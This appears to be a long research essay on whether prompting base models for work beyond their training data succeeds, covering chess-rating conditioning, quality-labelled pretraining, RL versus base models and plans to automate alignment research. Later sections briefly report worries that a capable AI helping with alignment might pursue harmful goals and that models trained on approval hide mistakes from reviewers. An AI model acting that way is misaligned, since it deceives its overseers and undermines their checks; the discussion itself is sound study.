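The openings that most helped Olmo resembled text in its training data. Someone who wants work better than anything in those data has to describe a kind of document the data don't contain, and training never rewarded or penalized any particular response to such a description.

Suppose a model is trained on chess games whose headings give the players' ratings, none above 2800, and a user types a heading with a rating of 3600. The model could play like a 2800, the top of the range in its data. It could extend the trend of moves improving with rating and play better than anyone in its data. It could ignore the rating and play at ordinary quality. Or it could treat the heading as a typing error, a joke or a fraud, and play the way people play in games with false headings. A perfect predictor would weigh these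 responses by how likely each explanation of the heading is. A real network might instead produce nonsense because the input is unfamiliar.

### A "verified proof" of an open theorem

The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved statement about prime numbers. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* speculated that a model might write a valid proof of it if prompted with "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively". The commenter thought this conceivable even if no author in the training data could have found the proof, as long as one might plausibly appear on the internet one day.

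Suppose a prompt announces a verified proof of an open theorem, and only one in 1,000 texts that make this announcement contains a real proof. The others come from cranks, hoaxers, novelists and honest mathematicians who made a mistake. The user then adds details, such as the name of a journal, that are 100 times likelier to accompany a real proof than a false one. These details raise the odds of a real proof from 1:999 to 100:999, so even a perfect predictor would write a real proof only about 9% of the time.

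A second set of details would raise the probability to 91% if it were as strong as the first and independent of it. But someone who invents a journal can also invent the referees' reports. Given the first details, the second set may be only twice as likely to accompany a real proof as a fake one, which would raise the probability to 17%. The theorem might also be false, in which case no heading can get the predictor to write a real proof.

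Even if the model treats the heading as true, it still has to find the proof. Suppose an imperfect model would write a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts if it fully accepted the heading. If it instead assigns a 9% probability to the heading being true, it succeeds about once in 110,000 attempts. Removing all doubt about the heading would make success only 11 times as likely, and to improve the odds further, the user would need a more capable model.

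The model's own writing then becomes part of the evidence. If its first lemma is vague in a way that is five times more likely in a false proof than in a correct one, the probability that the proof is correct falls from 9% to 2%, and the rest of the proof will probably read like a crank's.

### Asking early GPT-3 models to solve alignment

Hubinger and colleagues actually made such a request in the earlier example, when they asked GPT-3.5 for a full solution to the alignment problem. The model wrote an ordinary article when given only a title, and announced a solution when the title included the name of a research organisation. Both outputs were first attempts at temperature zero, so they are only two anecdotes. Hubinger and colleagues had previously used an example with a future date instead of the organisation's name, but they removed it after further tests convinced them that the effect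 wasn't clearly real.

GPT-3.5 had gone through post-training, so the base model davinci is a better test of conditioning. Given some of these prompts at temperature zero, davinci often repeated itself or recited memorised passages. It also seemed to predict that the title would not be followed by a real solution.

For models that predict only what could exist today, they suggest removing from the training text whatever makes the request implausible, but this fails if the model learns to predict the filtering. They also mention a more favourable possibility, that a model given some unusually good alignment research might infer a world where the whole field is further along and continue as a researcher there would. This would be a case of continuing the trend, but the model might instead infer that the research is fictional, fraudulent or written by an AI.

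### Conditioning on an author and on an outcome

An expert persona describes an author, while the heading about a verified proof describes an outcome. These two kinds of request have different ceilings. Suppose a mathematician succeeds in 10% of her attempts to prove a theorem. Given only her name, a perfect predictor writes a valid proof 10% of the time. Given her name and the fact that this attempt succeeded, it writes a valid proof every time. If success depends only on the text itself, then

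P(text | author, success) = P(text | author) × P(success | text) / P(success | author)

Conditioning on success multiplies the original probability of each valid proof by 1 / 0.1, making it ten times as likely, and reduces the probability of each invalid proof to zero. This can give work that is consistently better than the author's usual work, though the author might have written each text on a good day.

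This works only if the model can tell which texts succeed. A model that can't will write the same mixture as before and succeed 10% of the time. A model that recognises every success but mistakes a fifth of the failures for successes will succeed 36% of the time.

The user's prompt also contains only a written claim of success, and people make such claims about failures too. A check is much stronger evidence. A reliable program that checks formal proofs examines the text the model actually wrote and rejects a false proof whatever its heading claims, while the written claim stays the same however bad the proof is. The table compares the claim with the check for a perfect predictor, using a claim that is 100 times more likely to accompany a success than a failure.

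| How often the author succeeds | Right answers with only the author's name | With a written claim of success | After a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

For the last column, the user prompts with only the author's name and keeps drawing texts until one passes, which takes an average of ten attempts in the first row and a million in the last. The claim works nearly as well as the check when the author often succeeds, but is almost useless for work far beyond the author's record.

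The earlier chess heading "White wins" also stated an outcome, but it improved each move only slightly because a single move rarely decides a game. Models that choose actions to match a requested reward, such as the 2021 Decision Transformer, face the same limit when the requested reward is higher than any in their data.

### Chess ratings in the prompt

Chess offers a cleaner test, because a rating is a request for quality on a known scale. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess, each with both players' ratings at the start. Allie has one learned input for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and represents a rating of *k* as a mixture of the two:

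input = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − *k*) / 2500

The formula represents a rating of 2500 as 20% weak and 80% strong. It can also represent 3500, as minus 20% weak and 120% strong, but extending the input this way does not guarantee stronger play.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested the chess model Allie in games against people rated from 1000 to 2600. Even within that range, requesting a high rating did not make Allie play at that level. When set to match its opponent's rating, it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100 but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Fixing the requested rating at 2500 and always taking the most probable move raised the latter figure to 2260. Allie reached 2528 only when they added a search, which tried an average of 50 continuations per position and used Allie's own predictions of who would win. The search tried more continuations in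 positions where Allie predicted that people would think longer. With the same amount of search spread evenly over all positions, Allie reached 2318.

Strong players calculate ahead, and a single pass through this network apparently couldn't reproduce the results of that calculation. If asking for 2500 gives 2136, there is little reason to expect that asking for 3500 would give 3500. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* had claimed that training on human moves doesn't give human-level chess without an addition such as reinforcement learning. Allie learned only from human games and never went through reinforcement learning, but it did need the search to match the strongest players it faced. (The chess models in *Transcendence*, which Zhang and colleagues found could beat their training games at low temperature, received no ratings, so they weren't responding to a request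 for better play.)

Maia-2 can't receive an out-of-range request because it sorts ratings into 11 groups, the highest of which is 2000 and above. Asking for 2800 gives it the same input as asking for 2000. Jiao and colleagues also found that their changes to the network did little near the top of the rating range. Retraining the last layer, which had helped a lot at low ratings, raised the share of best moves only from 89.4% to 91.2% for ratings between 1800 and 1999. In another experiment, strengthening internal features related to threats on the board raised the share from 14.4% to 42.7% for ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 90.7% for ratings between 1800 and 1999.

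These experiments left little room for improvement at Maia-2's highest rating, because the model already found the best move in every position at that rating. Jiao and colleagues also used those moves as the targets for retraining, so their results don't show whether the model could do better than its own best.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) suggests one reason a trend might not continue. The experiment measured which attention layers mattered most when the network chose a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. Each of the 18 increases in the requested rating moved the most important layers deeper into the network, for all four kinds of piece tested. This shift has to stop at the last layer, though play might stop improving earlier or improve in some other way.

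In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) present a chess model that lets users request a playing rating in ordinary sentences. They attached a text encoder to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself. They froze that network and trained only the new parts, using human games. They report that the model's play varies continuously with the rating in the prompt. But their benchmarks measure how well the model predicts human moves, so they can't score its response to a prompt for a rating above any human's. If such a prompt did produce superhuman moves, the ability might well come from self-play instead of from predicting people.

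In these experiments, the closest equivalent to asking for higher quality than the training data contain is the skill vector that Karvonen added to a chess network's internal state, because the experimenter can use it to push the network as far as they like. The vector did little from the normal starting position, even in a smaller network, where it raised the win rate from 49.6% to 54.8%. Karvonen suggests this may be because the training games had an average rating of 1690, which was already above the network's own ability, so predicting even stronger players couldn't help much.

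Karvonen's classifier labelled 99.4% of 4,000 games as low-skill after 20 random moves, so the larger gain in such games probably came from correcting a skill estimate that had fallen too low. When he made the push too large, the network's play got worse, and it wrote illegal moves and random characters.

### Quality labels in pretraining

Developers can avoid some of the trouble with written claims by labelling the training text themselves. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using a reward model, a program that estimates how well a text fits human preferences. They put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored at or above a threshold, and a "bad" marker before the rest. The language model then learned by ordinary next-token prediction, and a user could ask for better text by starting the prompt with the "good"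 marker.

Korbak and colleagues compared five training methods on three tasks. Labelling gave one of the best trade-offs between following human preferences and keeping the model's abilities. The model trained this way also did as well on other tasks as one with standard pretraining. Using human feedback during pretraining worked much better than adding it afterwards by fine-tuning, when the model had to unlearn undesirable behaviour it had already learned.

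These markers are more reliable than an author's claim to expertise because one program applied the same rule to every line. However, the program may give high scores to text that only looks good. If a quarter of the text passes the threshold, someone who uses the marker in a prompt is asking for text typical of that quarter. Developers could raise the threshold or use more grades, but the highest grade would still describe text already in the training data, and a stricter grade would leave fewer examples to learn from.

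A marker for "better than anything here" would mean nothing to the model, and unfamiliar input can harm its performance. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the labelled models lost some ability on one measure, and suggests this happened because the test text, unlike the training text, had no markers. In another experiment, introducing the markers after pretraining caused a notable drop in alignment and ability over the first 100 million tokens.

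One way to exceed the highest grade in the training data is to create better examples. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 method by Lu and colleagues that samples new texts from a model, sorts them into finer grades, trains the model on them, then asks for the highest grade. If some of the new texts are better than the old ones, the top grade represents better writing than before. This requires further training, so a prompt alone can't do it.

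### Reviews and proteins beyond the labelled range

Padmakumar and colleagues tested requests for scores outside the training range. They used Yelp reviews with sentiment scores from 1 to 5, but trained their models only on labelled examples between 2 and 4. They then had the models rewrite reviews to score above 4.5 or below 1.5, and scored the results with a separate classifier trained on the full range.

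One model received the desired score as part of its input, much as a chess model receives a rating. Another learned only to make small edits that raised or lowered the sentiment, and applied ten in a row. In one version, a scoring program trained on the range from 2 to 4 also chose the best of five candidates at each step. The table shows how often each method reached its target.

| Method | Targets inside the labelled range | Targets beyond it |
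|---|---|---|
| Requesting a score | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| Ten small edits | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| Ten small edits, with a scorer choosing | 92.1% | 61.0% |

Small edits have an advantage because making a review slightly more positive is a familiar task at every step, even after the review's score has passed 4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model, which learned from pairs of very similar reviews but had to make large changes in the test. Its failures are also hard to interpret because the success rates don't show whether it stopped near 4 or fell back to an ordinary score.

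*Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (Chan, Madani and colleagues, 2021) uses a different method, called GENhance. It compresses a text into a list of numbers, one of which tracks the quality the user wants to change. It then increases that number and turns the list back into text. Chan and colleagues trained GENhance on film reviews sorted into five grades, leaving out every strongly positive one. They had it write 25,000 reviews and used its own ranking to pick the top 1,000.

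When the training set included 200 mildly positive reviews, a classifier judged 49.7% of the selected outputs to be strongly positive. When it included no positive reviews, the share fell to 21.4%. Generating ordinary reviews and picking the best with a separate ranking program gave 26.7% with the mildly positive reviews and 11.4% without them. Including even these few examples near the target more than doubled the share with both methods.

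Human judges were less impressed by the version that had seen no positive reviews. They found its reviews about as positive as real mildly positive ones, but less fluent. One GENhance sample begins, "You will laugh very well and laugh so much".

The test was also easier than it looks. Chan and colleagues started from T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, which must have included plenty of enthusiastic writing. Padmakumar and colleagues also used T5 for their review models. These models lacked labelled examples of extreme reviews, but they had probably been trained on similar sentences. Sentiment is also unusually easy to exaggerate, since adding "very" is often enough, while no comparable edit makes an average research plan brilliant.

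Proteins are a harder test because there is no simple edit for making one more stable, as adding an adverb can strengthen a sentence. Both groups tried to design more stable variants of part of ACE2, the human protein the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. They measured stability as a computed change in energy, where lower means more stable. GENhance generated 250,000 sequences and selected 100. Chan and colleagues estimated a 77% chance that one of these selected sequences would be more stable than the best training example, compared with 3% for the separate generator and ranking program.

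Padmakumar and colleagues trained their editing model on protein variants with stability values between −4 and 10, then counted how many of 10,000 new sequences fell below each of several targets. When a scorer chose among the model's outputs, 97.4% fell below −2.5, which is inside the training range. Beyond that range, 36.1% fell below −5, 9.8% below −6 and 1.9% below −7. The model continued the trend, but its success rate dropped quickly as the targets moved further from the training data. In both studies a program calculated the stability, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether the new proteins were more stable.

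Their second protein task was even harder. They wanted fitter variants of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, but trained the model only on variants less fit than the natural one, which has a score of 0. Another neural network estimated the fitness of the new sequences. With the scorer, 22.3% of them beat the natural one, but only 3.6% scored above 1 and 0.2% above 2.

The scorer was part of the problem. Its estimates correlated with fitness at 0.82 on the variants it had trained on, but at only 0.34 on the fitter ones. In the ACE2 task, where the scorer remained reliable down to about −5, using it raised the success rate at that target from 6.2% to 36.1%. In the virus task, using it raised the share that beat the natural variant only from 18.8% to 22.3%.

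## Whether the results of 2026 systems come from conditioning or from further training

Asking a model for work better than any in its training data had modest effects in those experiments. But in 2026, AI systems produced mathematics that nobody had managed before, and in one study they were more persuasive than champion debaters. If good prompts explain these results, base models may be capable of much more than they showed in the experiments. However, these systems had much more than a prompt, almost certainly including further training.

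### Mathematics and persuasion beyond the human record

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's flagship model in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The person who wrote each problem already knew the answer, so this score is evidence about the third level on the scale, the best author on each question. Open problems are a harder test. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that in May an unreleased model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

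On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Many are still unverified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of an error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

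A more thoroughly checked result followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the open theorem in the earlier example. He had found the proof, which consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), so it didn't come from typing a heading about a verified proof and letting a model continue.

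A proof that nobody had found may still be within reach of max human. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result after checking that its Lean version matched the problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did what a larger group of brilliant people could have done. It is harder to tell whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within reach of max human, because many of the best mathematicians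 had worked on it for over a century.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which came partly from the UK AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than debaters from world championships and winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the experts could choose their issues and prepare. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. After coaching, however, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from supplying more information faster.

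### What the systems had besides a prompt

OpenAI credits Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The average result in the October release took as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician also guided the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and says he found a substitute for the step that didn't carry over. Claude worked out how long the resulting chain of transformations had to be, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

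Human guidance isn't always important. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three computer scientists who solved a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. They wrote that a later version of Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". But their statement doesn't show whether the ideas came from pretraining or from what OpenAI did to the model afterwards.

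Companies can also choose which successes to publish. In July, OpenAI presented ten results by an internal version of Astra, and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This makes those two results look more like combinations of different authors' knowledge, which Abreu and colleagues studied and which next-token training can produce to some extent.

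Separating the effects of prompting and training would require comparing these systems with their underlying base models on the same problems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison, and OpenAI didn't release the prompts for its October results. Most of the evidence on what reinforcement learning adds comes from much smaller models that anyone can download.

### Why the number of attempts matters

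Researchers often compare models by pass@k, in which one correct answer out of *k* is enough. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the problem within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 0.5% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. It looks incapable if it gets only one attempt, but it has a 99.3% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

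Suppose there is also an easier problem, which the base model solves 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises this rate to 80% but lowers the rate on the hard problem to zero. The table shows the average share of the two problems that each model solves.

| Attempts per problem | Base model on the hard problem | Base model on both | Trained model on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.25% | 40% |
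| 10 | 4.9% | 35% | 50% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 69.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but someone who can check a thousand answers is better off with the base model. Lean makes that much checking possible in mathematics, and tests do much the same for programs. Someone with a thousand research plans and no way to check them would still have only a 0.5% chance of picking a good one at random. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that pass@k shows only that a correct answer is reachable.

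### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossover in real models. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

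In one training run, the share of training problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, and some other solutions harder to find.

With so many attempts, a model could get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning. They also found the crossover in programming, where tests make lucky guesses very unlikely. However, their starting models for programming had already gone through some post-training.

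They then checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. The base model gave those solutions low perplexity, similar to that of its own more typical answers. This check covered only two competition problems, so the pass@k comparison is much stronger evidence. By contrast, distillation (fine-tuning on the answers of a more capable model) raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts they tried.

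Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair, so the study doesn't test how much good conditioning could have helped. Without examples, the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so a better prompt might have moved the crossover to a much smaller number of attempts.

Some evidence points the other way. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which trained models on expert discussions, found that reinforcement learning gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a clear lead that lasted as the number of attempts grew. The paper interprets this as a sign of new reasoning abilities. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the lead shrank. But the experiment stopped at 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The trained model in the table above is also still ahead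 at ten attempts.

Reinforcement learning can produce abilities that aren't in human data, as AlphaGo Zero showed. Yue and colleagues' claim is only about the methods developers were using on language models at the time. They suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts over many turns and sees the results, might do more. The systems of late 2026 may well have been trained in both ways.

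Even if reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, it can make an enormous difference to long work. Suppose a proof needs ten steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right once in 200 attempts. If nobody can check a step until the proof is complete, the model needs about 10²³ attempts on average. A trained model that gets each step right half the time needs about 1,000. The base model could in principle write the same proof, but 10²³ attempts are too many to run. If a program can check each step separately, the base model needs only about 2,000 attempts in total. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Saying that a base model already has an ability is therefore informative only if the model shows that ability in a feasible number of attempts.

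### Sharpening a base model without training it

If good solutions are already among a base model's likelier outputs, a better way of sampling might find them without further training. Low temperature, which acts like a majority vote, does this one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead sharpened the probabilities of whole answers. If *p*(*x*) is the base model's probability of a complete answer *x*, the sharpened probability is

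*p*(*x*)^α / Σ *p*(*y*)^α

where α is greater than 1 and the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. This is called the power distribution.

The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose a model starts with one approach 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it starts with a second approach, which it always continues in the same way. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first step, so the model picks the first approach 69% of the time. If the probabilities of whole answers are squared instead, the model picks the second approach 82% of the time, because that approach's one answer has a probability of 40%, while each of the first approach's ten answers has a probability of 6%.

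Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used an approximation. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It needs no training and no outside check. They report that a single answer produced this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. The method is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster. The faster version did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark in mathematics, science or programming.

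*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) disputes the explanation for these gains. It found that the approximations never converge to the power distribution and behave more like a search guided by the model's probabilities. When the researchers fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, accuracy improved only modestly, by amounts that varied between models. Drawing several answers and selecting the best did as well or better. Sharpening may therefore matter less than generating many candidates and choosing well among them.

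Karan and Du's result is good evidence that ordinary sampling understates what some base models can do. It is weaker evidence that base models can exceed the best humans, because sharpening, like sampling at low temperature, makes rare good ideas even rarer.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one base model and train a copy of it with reinforcement learning. Researchers would then give both models the same unsolved problems. The base model would attempt them once with a plain prompt and once with the best available prompt, chosen using separate problems. The difference between those two results would show what conditioning adds, and the trained copy's results would show whether further training adds more.

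Wang and colleagues' experiment with Olmo comes closest to a fair test of what can be learned from human text, since two well-chosen tokens brought the base model up to the level of its further-trained version. But the problems had known answers, and Olmo's training data included synthetic examples of reasoning. A fair test would need a base model trained without the output of post-trained models, which may be hard to find among the most capable models.

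A comparison at equal computation has to count the computation used for training. If training uses as much as four million attempts and there are 4,000 problems, the base model should get 1,000 extra attempts at each problem. It would almost certainly solve a problem that it gets right once in 200 attempts, but would have only a 0.1% chance of solving one that it gets right once in a million. If the trained copy solved many of these harder problems, further training would have added something that no practical amount of prompting could replace.

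The same checker would verify both models' proofs, and the researchers would write the formal statement of each problem in advance, because a proof can pass the checker but prove something other than what the accompanying paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to a problem about fluid motion, though the Lean proof probably does solve the problem.

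OpenAI may already have most of what it needs to test how much of the October mathematics the base model could produce before further training. It has a set of about 4,000 problems, and *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that most of the October results came from one fixed procedure. The test would run the base model through the same procedure, with a prompt suited to a base model.

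## Whether alignment research needs better-than-human work

How much that test matters depends on how good alignment research has to be. Hubinger and colleagues hope that research below the level of the best humans will be enough to align the next generation of models. If so, a predictor that only matched good human researchers would be extremely valuable, because its owner could run thousands of copies. If alignment depends on ideas that almost no human researcher would have, a limit near human level would be a much bigger problem.

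### More researchers, working faster

Jan Leike set out the best-known version of this hope on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He called the plan "A minimal viable product for alignment", after the business term for the simplest product that is good enough to use. People would build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to help align more capable systems, so they wouldn't have to solve every alignment problem themselves.

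Leike argued that such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many more things at once. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned either, since it could do useful research without access to the internet and without telling people everything it knew. He thought the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out. Software that could do the work would let organisations make progress by buying more computing power.

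The possible gain is large. If a good researcher gets one important result in 20 years of work, 1,000 copies of an equally good AI, each working ten times as fast, would get about 500 a year. None of those results would have to be better than the researcher's own. (This assumes that the copies don't all have the same ideas.)

In 2023, OpenAI announced a team with a similar plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on an AI safety podcast, describes the aim as building a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

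### Whether checking research is easier than producing it

Leike also asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above a typical idea, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. But a reader has to pick out the best idea, and how good their choice is depends on the correlation between their scores and the ideas' true quality. The table shows the average quality of the chosen idea for different correlations, in standard deviations above a typical idea.

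| Correlation between score and quality | Best-looking of 100 ideas | Best-looking of a million ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A reader whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of ideas needs a million ideas to find one about as good as a perfect judge would find among 100. If the correlation is only 0.1, the reader gains almost nothing from having more ideas to choose from.

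Leike thinks readers can judge well enough. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In the discussion under his 2022 post, one reader agreed, saying it is clearly easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one. Another guessed in reply that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and added that nobody has proved AES secure. Both can be right, because judging a single cipher is quick only for people who can draw on decades of earlier work on attacks. Alignment researchers have much less earlier work to draw on.

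The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that the main obstacle to doing so is the ignorance of the person asking. He started from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A better expert wouldn't help, because the client can't ask a sensible question or understand the answer. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position.

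He applied the argument to prompting. People who know nothing about programming can't reliably hire a good programmer, because they can't tell which programmers are good. Similarly, a user who isn't an expert can't reliably prompt a model to simulate one, because the user can't tell a simulated expert from a simulated amateur. In his example, a user asks a GPT model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would follow that question on the internet, and the user takes the reply for an honest forecast. Trial and error wouldn't fix this, because the user never notices that anything is wrong.

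A commenter objected that this argument proves too much, since most office jobs consist of work that somebody has outsourced. A later reviewer of the post argued that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, even a researcher who had solved the problem would fail to convince anyone. Someone who distrusts outsourcing for this reason should be equally pessimistic about research by humans.

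Wentworth expects a client who understands somewhat more to get somewhat better results, and he recommends that people who hope to delegate alignment learn more about it themselves. His disagreement with Leike is therefore largely one of degree. The user's judgement doesn't have to be perfect, but the table suggests that improving it may help more than generating a vast number of extra ideas.

Yudkowsky has a different doubt. According to a participant in the discussion of Leike's post, he is confident that any AI clever enough to help with alignment would also be clever enough to be trying to kill people. The participant found this unconvincing and thought Yudkowsky had never really explained it. The doubt is about systems that pursue goals, so it applies less to a model that only predicts. But by Hubinger and colleagues' argument about AI authors, prompting has a similar problem, because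 asking for better work makes a dangerous continuation more likely.

### Research that experiments can test and research that people must argue about

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people can check it. In some areas, progress means improving a number, such as a model's log loss. In ordinary science the questions are vaguer, but experiments and proofs settle many disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, people can check an answer only by thinking and arguing about it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

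Alignment research relies on measurement, experiment and argument. Developers can measure how often a model flatters its users and try to reduce that rate. Researchers can test whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways. But deciding which dangers to plan for, or whether a body of evidence shows that a new AI is safe, depends on argument. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good.

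Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about automating experimental alignment research at the level of top human experts. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will also take a lot of conceptual work, but thinks automated experiments could help people evaluate that work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce those results. He acknowledges that even unlimited work at the level of top experts may not be enough. In that case, he thinks people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

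In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried about the part of alignment research that depends on judgement. Their argument applies even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it a chance to do serious harm, so researchers test it on substitutes, such as questions that tempt it to lie. They then have to judge what the results imply about how it would act if it had that chance. When nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that an ether carried light waves, later experiments corrected them. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

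They also expect AI-written research to contain mistakes that are harder to spot than human ones. Training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. A plain predictor of human text avoids part of this problem because nobody has trained it to please reviewers. Its mistakes should be about as noticeable as those in human papers. But a user who draws 1,000 answers and keeps the most convincing one brings some of the problem back.

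Combining the evidence can go wrong even if each paper is sound. Suppose someone initially thinks an AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, it falls only to 33%. Bowkis and colleagues think that papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, including some that nobody has noticed. If so, running more copies would produce more papers without adding much evidence.

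### When ordinary work hides good work

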